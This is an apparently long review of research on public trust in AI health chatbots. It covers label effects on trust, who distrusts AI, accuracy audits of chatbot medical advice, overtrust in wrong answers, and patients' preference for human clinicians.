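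For the second experiment, Reis and colleagues recruited 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants again rated answers as more reliable and empathetic when they were labelled as a doctor's. They were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31 for both AI labels). At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 19.3% of those who saw the doctor's label, 18.5% of those who saw the AI label and 22.9% of those who saw the label for AI with a doctor, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The AI labels therefore did not noticeably reduce interest in the tool itself, though saving a link takes only one click and may be a weak sign of interest.

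Participants in both experiments had to imagine themselves as someone else, and they could not ask follow-up questions, which distinguish a chatbot from a leaflet. In the second experiment, the researchers also excluded the 9% who could not correctly name the source afterwards. This is a sensible check, but it means the results describe people who noticed the label. A small notice on a real website would probably have less effect.

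ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, but people still rate AI advice lower in more recent experiments. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the writer as well as the label. They took health professionals' answers from a public dataset and had GPT-4 answer the same questions at similar length. Each of their 142 participants read six answers, all by professionals or all by GPT-4, and half of the answers carried a false label. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

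| Actual writer | Labelled as a professional's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

In a study by Sun and colleagues, participants trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals' text, by 0.08 points on average, but they trusted text labelled as a professional's 0.22 points more than text labelled as AI-written. With truthful labels, the professionals' answers therefore scored higher, at 4.01 compared with 3.87 for GPT-4's. Whether the question was about general health, symptoms or treatment made no clear difference. The effect sizes were 0.14 for the writer and 0.39 for the label. The label effect may be somewhat too high, because every participant saw both labels and could have guessed what the experiment was about. About nine in ten participants were under 35, so the study provides little evidence about older patients.

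*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested how the labelled source of health advice affected trust among 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read advice about diet and cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing one's eggs, labelled as coming from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. For the diet and chest scenarios, the nurse's advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13, so the AI nurse's medical training gave it no advantage over ChatGPT. Participants also considered the licensed nurse more competent than the AI nurse (d = 0.58) and more benevolent (d = 0.50).

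These effects are about twice as large as those in the first experiment by Reis and colleagues, but that does not show that distrust has grown. Landrum and colleagues asked participants to rate the source itself, and people's general opinion of AI probably affects such ratings more than ratings of a particular answer. Participants also did not reject the AI sources, whose average scores for competence and benevolence were all above the midpoint of the scale.

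The content of the advice mattered too. Half of the participants read accurate advice that went against common sense, for instance that a person's chest discomfort was probably acid reflux and not a reason to go to the emergency room. This advice scored 3.12 for credibility, compared with 3.46 for advice that people would expect, and the gap was about the same whether the advice came from the nurse or from AI. Landrum and colleagues conclude that content matters more than the source. This was true for whether the patient should take the advice, where content explained about 5% of the variation and the source 1%, but for credibility each explained about 3%. A person who dismisses a chatbot's answer may therefore be doing so because it is surprising, and might not have believed a nurse either.

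### Why the label lowers the rating of a good answer

People without medical training can judge whether an answer is clear, detailed and polite, and language models are good at writing such answers. Reis and colleagues note that even doctors rated a language model's replies to patients as better and more empathetic than other doctors' replies when they did not know who had written them. But most readers cannot judge whether an answer is correct. A label naming the source gives them some evidence of that, which may explain why it changed ratings of reliability but not of clarity.

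It can be rational to trust the same advice less when it is labelled as coming from AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader believes doctors' answers are right 95% of the time and chatbots' answers 85% of the time, and that a layperson would notice something odd in half of all wrong answers and in no correct ones. If the reader notices nothing odd in an answer, the chance that it is right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 97%, if it came from a doctor, and 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5), or 92%, if it came from a chatbot. The chatbot's figure falls to 86% if its writing is so smooth that a layperson notices only one in ten of its mistakes. A reader can therefore admire a chatbot's answer and still have reason to trust it less than the same text from a doctor. Reis and colleagues call the label effect a bias, which is fair only if readers are wrong to expect more mistakes from AI.

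Empathy needs a different explanation, since a sympathetic sentence can't be medically wrong. When a doctor writes that a symptom must be frightening, the patient learns that someone has thought about how they feel. The same words from a chatbot may seem formulaic. Reis and colleagues suggest that people associate doctors with care and respect and find AI dehumanising. They also suggest uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI will overlook what is particular to each patient, but they did not measure it, and their participants were reading about other people's problems.

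People also draw opposite conclusions from where AI gets its information. One participant told Sun and colleagues that a professional had learned factual information in school, whereas AI had learned from online sources that were not all factual. Others thought that access to more databases could make AI more knowledgeable than any one person. Some ignored the label and checked the information elsewhere.

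### Who distrusts AI most

In Britain, women are considerably more wary than men on nearly every question that King's College London asked.

| View of AI in healthcare | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious about safety and accuracy | 31% | 46% |
| Opposed to AI in clinical decisions | 30% | 46% |
| Uncomfortable if a GP used a chatbot in a consultation | 45% | 65% |
| Uncomfortable with identifiable records training AI | 41% | 53% |
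| A professional must always review AI's decisions | 31% | 40% |

The gap between women and men was much smaller among the hospital patients. Busch and colleagues found that 45% of women and 51% of men had much or very much confidence that AI can improve healthcare. Their survey covered many countries and took place three years earlier, so part of the British gap may be local or recent. Neither survey shows what causes the gap.

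Age has no consistent effect on trust. In the British survey, 49% of those aged 18 to 24 opposed AI in clinical decisions, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Yet only 21% of the youngest group thought that a professional must always review AI's decisions about their care, compared with 47% of the oldest. The youngest group had only 222 people, but both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Young adults may dislike the idea in general but accept it for a minor complaint or once AI has proved accurate. In the hospital survey, age made no significant difference to general attitudes. Patients aged 48 or under were less worried than older patients about losing contact with doctors (57% against 67%), but just as worried about their data (53% in both groups).

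Busch and colleagues found that 56% of patients in very poor health had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. Seriously ill people have more to lose from a mistake, and they may have had more bad experiences of healthcare. But only about 200 patients described their health as very poor, and some of the gap could come from people who ticked the lowest box for every question.

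Patients who knew more about AI also tended to trust it more. Of those who called themselves AI experts, 77% were confident that AI can improve healthcare, compared with 36% of those who had never heard of it. Working on AI presumably attracts people who already think well of it. All of these figures come from patients who happened to pick up a questionnaire, half of them in radiology departments, so they do not represent any country's population. The questions were also about AI in general, and most patients knew little about it that year.

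A person's general feeling about AI seems to matter more than their age or education. Kikuchi and colleagues found a 39-point gap in use between Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI and those who are more concerned than excited, with people who feel both equally in between. The gaps were smaller between adults under 30 and those aged 65 and over (44% against 17%), and between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education (44% against 23%). These figures measure use rather than trust, but they suggest that many people judge health chatbots by what they think of AI as a whole, including worries unrelated to medicine.

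### Does familiarity bring trust?

People who use health chatbots trust them far more than people who don't, so it may seem that trying one would persuade the rest. British figures on doctors who use chatbots seem to support this. King's College London found that 8% of adults had been in a consultation where a clinician used an AI chatbot, and 54% of them had felt comfortable with it. Among other adults, 24% thought they would feel comfortable.

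But the 8%, only 171 people, may already have been unusual. A doctor might be more likely to open a chatbot in front of a patient who seems at ease with technology, and a patient who likes AI might be more likely to notice and remember it. These patients were also asked about a real consultation that had gone well or badly, while the others were asked about an imaginary one. People often expect to mind a new thing more than they do, so familiarity may well explain part of the gap, but these figures don't show how much.

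The Saudi comparison found much less difference between users and non-users. Al Suwaidan and colleagues found that 45% of the ChatGPT users they surveyed did not appreciate the accuracy and reliability of its health information, while 44% of non-users were not confident that the information was reliable. Among users, 55% worried about privacy and 56% about security, compared with 59% and 64% of non-users. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education and income, which removes some of the usual explanations for how much their answers differed.

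With only 61 non-users, however, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points or more in how much the two groups doubted the answers. The wording also differed slightly between the groups. Among users, 70% disagreed that they often used ChatGPT for health information, so most had little experience of its medical advice. One of the larger differences was unexpected, as 38% of non-users but only 20% of users thought that technology like ChatGPT could reduce their visits to a doctor. Perhaps people who have tried it expect less of it.

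In the American experiment, Landrum and colleagues found that people who had used AI tools more gave higher ratings for competence and benevolence to every source, including the human nurse. If using AI taught people to trust AI, it should have raised the AI sources' ratings more than the nurse's, but there was no clear sign of that. More likely, people who try new tools are somewhat more trusting in general, or more comfortable getting advice online.

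Distrust of doctors may also matter. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of medicine, such as those who believed they understood their health better than most doctors do, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18). The correlation explains only about 3% of the variation in ratings, and there was no such link for ChatGPT. Still, some people may start using AI because they have lost faith in doctors. A survey would count them as users who trust AI, even though their trust did not come from using it.

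To test whether familiarity builds trust, researchers would have to give a health chatbot to randomly chosen people for a few months and compare them with people who did not get one. Even if familiarity did increase trust, that trust might not match how accurate the chatbot is. Someone who asks about a rash and sees it fade within a week will probably think well of the answer, but most rashes fade anyway. People rarely learn whether a chatbot was right, so they can grow comfortable with it over time without learning when to doubt it.

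## Whether the distrust is warranted

Distrust is warranted when acting on a chatbot's answers would do more harm than ignoring them. That depends on how often the answers are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 100 health questions, and it answers 80 well and 20 badly. Ignoring a good answer adds one day of discomfort, and following a bad one adds three. Following every answer then means 60 extra days of discomfort (20 × 3), and ignoring every answer means 80, so trusting the chatbot is slightly better. If following a bad answer adds five days instead of three, following every answer means 100 extra days, and distrust is better. The two are equally good at four days, because there are four times as many good answers as bad ones.

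People who can't spot wrong answers can still do better than trusting every answer or none, by deciding which types of question to trust the chatbot on. Suppose someone asks it 100 questions. Sixty ask for general information, such as what a drug is for, and the chatbot answers 57 of them well. The other 40 ask whether a symptom needs a doctor, and it answers only 23 of them well. Someone who follows only the general information acts on 3 bad answers and misses 23 good ones.

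| What the person does | Days lost if a bad answer costs 3 | Days lost if a bad answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 60 | 100 |
| Ignores every answer | 80 | 80 |
| Follows only the general information | 32 | 38 |

The last row shows calibrated trust. Real mistakes vary far more in severity than these, since most do no harm and a few could be fatal. The harm from ignoring a good answer also varies, and is small for someone who can easily phone a nurse.

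### What happens when ordinary people ask

Language models do very well on medical licensing exams, but exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected, whereas patients have to decide for themselves what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference this makes with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024.

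Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

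With the full text of a scenario and no human involved, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one no more than 48% of the time.

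The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with over 90% when they were given the whole scenario. About half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the problem, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. The chatbots made mistakes too. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words,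 but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap between the models alone and the people using them in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a model that listed many possibilities had an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 conditions on average. The participants also weren't ill and had little at stake. Someone with a real headache might ask more questions, but they might also be frightened, and they would have no written summary of their symptoms.

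Knowing what to do matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the condition, and participants who used chatbots were not measurably better at choosing a course of action than those who used an ordinary web search. A participant who distrusted chatbots and went to the NHS website instead would probably have done about as well. Both groups also tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Better communication between participants and chatbots would have helped only up to a point, because the models chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time even when tested without participants.

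Testing chatbots on simulated patients does not reliably reveal these problems. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

### Accuracy tests from 2026

Most research on the accuracy of health chatbots doesn't involve users, so it measures how good the answers are when a researcher asks the questions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) covers 286 studies available by July 2025. Only about half had participants other than people who rated the chatbot's output, and half of those had fewer than 100 participants.

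One of the most worrying results comes from an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) in February 2025. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. According to HealthDay (2026), 49.6% of the answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

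Half is probably too high an estimate for everyday questions, because Tiller's team chose subjects that attract misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Some real users also ask leading questions, though, especially after reading an advertisement for a stem cell clinic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

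Chatbots also gave many bad answers to questions that patients might ask. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), gives examples from what seems to be the same test. The chatbots recommended giving water to infants, left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history.

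A stricter test, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), examined how 21 models reasoned through 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and included two from DeepSeek. Each case began with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what is wrong, and then moved to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment.

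The models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. But Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, points out that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. The 80% is less bad than it sounds, because a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that found four of five possible diseases would have failed. Overall accuracy, which seems to include partial credit, was between 81% and 90%. Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, so the models may have done worse than they would for a member of the public.

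Even so, differential diagnosis was the weakest area for these models, and it is closest to what people at home ask for. Someone who types in a list of symptoms has no scan or blood test to narrow the possibilities. The 90% for final diagnoses is more relevant to a patient who already has test results and wants to understand them.

Tests published in the second half of 2026 used somewhat newer models. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions about individual cases, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician. The doctor a patient could realistically see instead of using a chatbot is often less senior, however, and the models matched or beat a mid-career doctor on the exam as a whole.

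*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November, tested four chatbots on questions about a wrist cartilage injury. Of 44 answers, 8 contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none were potentially harmful. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave 4 of these, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave no inaccurate or misleading answers. Each chatbot gave only 11 answers, so a clean record is weak evidence of accuracy. A chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong would still get all 11 right about 9% of the time.

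Even careful users can have difficulty checking an answer. In the rosacea comparison, 18% to 50% of the references from ChatGPT-5.2 and 10% to 58% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2 did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Invented references can make an answer look better supported than one with no references.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the best chatbots probably make fewer errors now. How much this helps users is less clear. A chatbot with more medical knowledge still can't account for a symptom the user hasn't mentioned, unless it asks. Newer models may well be better at asking, but researchers can only find out by watching people use them.

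### Trusting answers that are wrong

Some people misjudge chatbots' answers, either distrusting good ones or believing bad ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them as well. Four doctors judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each.

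In the first experiment, participants guessed whether each answer came from a doctor or from AI. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, participants rated answers without knowing the source. They found the high-accuracy AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. They also said they would likely follow the low-accuracy advice, including advice that could harm them or send them to a doctor unnecessarily.

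One of the questions shows how hard it can be for a layperson to judge an answer. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how a drainage tube treats it. The model's answer was that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed". This sounds cautious, but it doesn't mention the collapsed lung.

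The paper's title overstates its evidence. "Low accuracy" included answers that one doctor had marked "yes" and three had marked "maybe", which are doubtful rather than wrong. Some of the doctors' answers on HealthTap were also easy to match in quality. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, and one about taping an athlete's fingers has several spelling mistakes. Participants may have rated weak AI answers as highly as a doctor's partly because the doctor's answer looked hurried. Still, patients have little protection against doubtful answers if they cannot tell them from a doctor's.

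Rating an answer highly is also different from acting on it. In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people from several countries what they had done with health information they found online in the past year (*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2025). Of the 63 who had used a chatbot, 12 had cross-checked what it told them and 30 had followed its advice, so at least 18 (29%) had followed a chatbot's advice without cross-checking any of it.

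| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49% | 63% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31% | 65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36% | 50% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19% | 48% |

Chatbot users were less likely than search engine users to check the advice they got, but also less likely to follow it. Yun and Bickmore call this behavior more cautious, but only the lower rate of following fits that description. Perhaps some people ignored the chatbot's answer and so had no reason to check it. Others may have asked about things that hardly needed checking, such as an exercise plan. A search engine also makes checking easier because it shows several sources, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer. The chatbot figures have margins of error of 10 to 12 points, and the participants came from an online survey platform.

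How people checked health information may matter as much as whether they checked it. Search engine users who described how they checked what they found most often said they asked a health professional. Chatbot users reported no methods that involved one. They mostly used Google or an established health website, which may help them spot an invented treatment but cannot replace a physical examination of a lump.

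### Whether trust follows accuracy

In the British experiment, people's trust barely followed accuracy: they were only slightly better than chance at keeping a chatbot's right suggestions and dropping its wrong ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, slightly more than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

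In the American ratings, participants preferred the high-accuracy AI answers to the doctors' answers, but showed no clear preference for the low-accuracy AI answers over the doctors'. Some participants may therefore have noticed a difference in quality, but it was too small to put them off the low-accuracy answers.

A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. When a doctor hesitates, the patient learns that the diagnosis is uncertain. The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit answered with confidence and few caveats whether they were right or wrong, and they refused to answer only 2 of the 250 questions. Yet one participant in the study by Bean and colleagues explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A cautious tone may be just as misleading, as in the reply about lung surgery.

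There is less direct evidence that fluent writing makes people trust wrong answers. Shekar's participants said the AI answers were easier to understand than the doctors' (about 4.5 out of 5, against 4.3), which may have made them more convincing. But a computer analysis found no clear difference between the two sets of answers in length, emotional tone or readability. To separate fluency from accuracy, researchers would have to write polished and clumsy versions of both right and wrong answers and see which ones people believe. Trust also depends on the source label and on how surprising the advice is, and neither reliably shows whether the advice is right.

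People can sometimes test a chatbot's answer themselves. One participant in Bean's study withheld a symptom and later used it to check whether the chatbot's suggestions were right. This test is clever but risky if the person never mentions the symptom, since incomplete information was one of the main reasons the chatbots went wrong.

It may be more realistic for people to learn which kinds of question chatbots answer badly, as in the invented example. They may already vary what they ask. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 27% of chatbot users had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. But 21% had used a chatbot to diagnose themselves, about the same as the 20% who had used a search engine for it, even though diagnosis from symptoms alone is among the tasks chatbots have done worst on in tests.

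## Preference for a human clinician and for in-person care

Some people would rather see a doctor even when they think a chatbot's advice is good. They may prefer a human to a machine, a clinician they know to a stranger, or an in-person visit to a remote one. A video call with an unfamiliar GP, for example, meets only the first preference. Surveys usually treat all three as a single preference for doctors over AI.

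At an in-person visit, a doctor can press on a sore abdomen or notice a limp, while a chatbot depends on what the patient types or photographs. A doctor who has known a patient for years may remember that they play down pain. Some chatbots now save details from earlier conversations, but mostly ones the user chose to mention. Any human clinician can also feel concern for a patient and be held responsible for a mistake.

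Patients seem to care that a clinician is responsible, even one they never meet. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, 122 of 130 patients were comfortable with AI helping to read their prostate biopsy, as long as a pathologist remained responsible for the final report. Patients rarely meet the pathologist, so they were probably not thinking of bedside manner or a long relationship.

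Researchers have paid less attention to patients' own doctors than to human clinicians in general. For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, in 2020. Nearly all said they would rely heavily on their own doctor for guidance on whether to use AI in their diagnosis or treatment. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes interviews with ten Danish patients who trusted their GPs highly and accepted AI as support for the GP but not as a replacement.

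Loyalty to a familiar doctor has limits, though. King's College London asked people what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis. Only 26% wanted their own doctor to have the final decision, while 55% wanted a second doctor, quite possibly a stranger, to review the diagnosis first. Another 9% wanted to decide for themselves, and 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed that it was more accurate in such cases.

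There is also little evidence about in-person visits. The Tucson patients' views varied widely when they had to choose between a night in a sleep clinic, with a doctor interpreting the results, and a device at home, with AI interpreting them. But the home option also let them sleep in their own beds, which is attractive whoever interprets the results. In *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery*, Aras, Drakos and colleagues (2026) found that Americans who used telehealth had about 2.8 times the odds of using AI for their health. People who are used to remote care may miss in-person visits less, though the estimate is rough because only about 50 people in the survey used AI that way.

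### Uniqueness neglect

The best-known explanation of why people prefer a human to an equally good machine is uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient. The main evidence for it comes from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019). Two of these researchers wrote that people see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient", in an article quoted by Healthcare IT News in *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*.

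In experiments done before ChatGPT existed, participants judged imaginary automated services for problems such as stress, skin cancer and heart surgery. They were less likely to use a service from AI than a comparable one from a human, and they would pay more to switch from AI to a human than the reverse.

To find out why, the researchers looked at when the reluctance grew or disappeared. People who saw themselves as more unique were more reluctant to use AI. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were judging care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

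The result about other people's care is the most informative, because someone who thought machines were bad at medicine would not want one to treat a stranger either. However, people may also think less carefully about a stranger's care. The result about doctors is harder to interpret, because a doctor offers sympathy and responsibility as well as attention to unusual patients. It also conflicts with the later finding by Reis and colleagues that people rated advice no more highly when it was labelled as coming from AI and revised by a doctor than when it was labelled as coming from AI alone.

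Three of the 2019 experiments led to a dispute. In them, participants compared a human provider with an alternative, either another human or an AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the alternative. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out that participants preferred the AI when it performed better than the human provider.

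| Service | AI slightly better than the human | AI much better than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4 by more than chance would explain. The 2019 paper nevertheless described participants as resistant to AI even when the AI performed better, because they preferred a better AI less strongly than other participants preferred a better human. Better performance raised the scores by a similar amount for humans and AI, so participants seem to have rated the AI lower because it was a machine, but not by enough to outweigh a clear advantage in accuracy.

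Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) largely accepted this in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*. In a compensatory decision, a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. Their evidence included an experiment in which participants chose among providers that differed in accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%), price ($20, $40 or $60) and whether they were human. Whether the provider was human affected choices most, with accuracy a close second. That ranking depends on the range of options offered, and accuracy would surely have mattered more if it had ranged from 60% to 95%.

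Participants' scores also varied widely. The average score for an automated provider was −29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants leaned towards the automated provider.

### Attempts to make AI more personal

If people avoid AI because they expect it to treat them as an average case, personalising it should help. A larger experiment by Robertson and colleagues only partly supports this. In early 2021, they asked 2,675 American adults to imagine that their doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and to choose between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where AI would make the diagnosis. After weighting to match the population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% chose the AI clinic.

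The researchers randomly added or left out several sentences about the AI clinic. Mentioning a 45-minute interview with a trained counsellor about the patient's lifestyle, values and goals raised the odds of choosing AI by 27%, which is about 6 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Mentioning that advice would be tailored to the patient using 36 measurements and attributes made no clear difference.

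The counsellor was human, though, so this result shows the appeal of adding a person to the service, not of making the machine more attentive. The experiment also does not prove that tailoring is useless. Opinion was so evenly divided that a shift of 3 points would have removed the preference for the specialist, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

A chatbot can also be more personal if it remembers the patient. In *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would appreciate this or find it intrusive. According to *The AI doc will see you, if that's OK with you*, from Healthcare IT News, participants had two conversations with the same online doctor. In the second, the doctor either used the patient's first name and recalled what they had said, or asked for the same information again.

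TUN reports in *AI Doctors May Improve Patient Satisfaction With Personalized Care and Privacy Controls* that later research from Penn State found AI doctors that remembered social details, such as a patient's job and hobbies, could raise satisfaction if they also gave the patient control over privacy. Patients expect a family doctor to remember such details, but when a company's software does, they may wonder who else can see them.

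### When the AI is more accurate

In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, telling participants that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, or about 10 percentage points. By a rough calculation, nearly half of those participants still chose the specialist. When the patient's own doctor said that they had been recommending the AI clinic to all their patients and that appointments were available, the odds rose by 25%, or about 6 percentage points.

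Most of the Tucson patients also wanted to see only an oncologist about possible leukaemia, even though the interviewers had told them that the AI lab was more accurate and that they could pay $1,000 to use both. Several patients said they knew from experience that technology can fail, so some may have chosen the oncologist because they doubted that the AI lab was more accurate, rather than because they were willing to accept a worse diagnosis.

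A newer American experiment more directly compares how much a clinician's presence and accuracy matter to patients. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 adults around the end of 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. They were shown pairs of visits that differed in six ways and chose one from each pair. The table shows how much some of these features raised the chance that a participant would choose a visit.

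| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI about as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | 19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 32.5 |

Improving the AI from a GP's level to better than a specialist's added 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. If the effects add up, people would on average choose a GP-level AI with a clinician in the room over the best AI alone. But they would choose the best AI alone over a clinician with an AI worse than a GP, because the best AI adds 32.5 points and the clinician only 18.4. All the visits involved AI, so some participants may have wanted the clinician mainly to catch its mistakes.

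People facing a real operation gave similar answers. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) studied 36 patients awaiting a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor explained the operation and its risks to each patient. The first 12 patients then asked the doctor their questions. For the next 12, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, and for the last 12, the doctor used a version of ChatGPT that drew on the hospital's information.

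The researchers asked all the patients whether they would prefer information from a human doctor or significantly better information from AI with no doctor involved. Most chose the doctor. On a scale where 1 meant a slight preference for the doctor and 2 a moderate one, the group averages ranged from 0.58 to 2.33. The paper swaps the labels of the two options in one place, but its abstract and discussion report that patients preferred the doctor.

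Using the chatbot did not change this preference, even among patients with the customised version, who became more satisfied with how they received information. But with 12 patients in each group, the study could have detected only a large change. The question was also about consent to surgery, for which patients might want to meet someone from the team that will operate on them. They might care much less about whether a doctor is present when asking how to sleep after a hip replacement.

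### Which tasks people want a doctor for

King's College London asked people to compare AI with doctors on four tasks. Half compared AI with "a doctor", and the other half compared it with a tired doctor.

| Task | Trust a doctor more | Trust AI more | Trust a tired doctor more | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 5% | 55% | 12% |
| Setting priorities in A&E | 65% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
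| Predicting stroke risk | 58% | 13% | 45% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 17% | 40% | 24% |

The preference for a doctor is weakest for judging a photograph, where an examination or conversation adds least to the task as described, and strongest for therapy, which is mostly talking to someone.

Tiredness reduced trust in the doctor most for therapy, by 23 points, compared with 11 points for skin cancer. An exhausted therapist may stop listening, and being listened to is much of what patients come for. But trust in AI for therapy rose by only 7 points. Most of the others who lost trust in the tired doctor apparently either trusted both about the same or didn't know.

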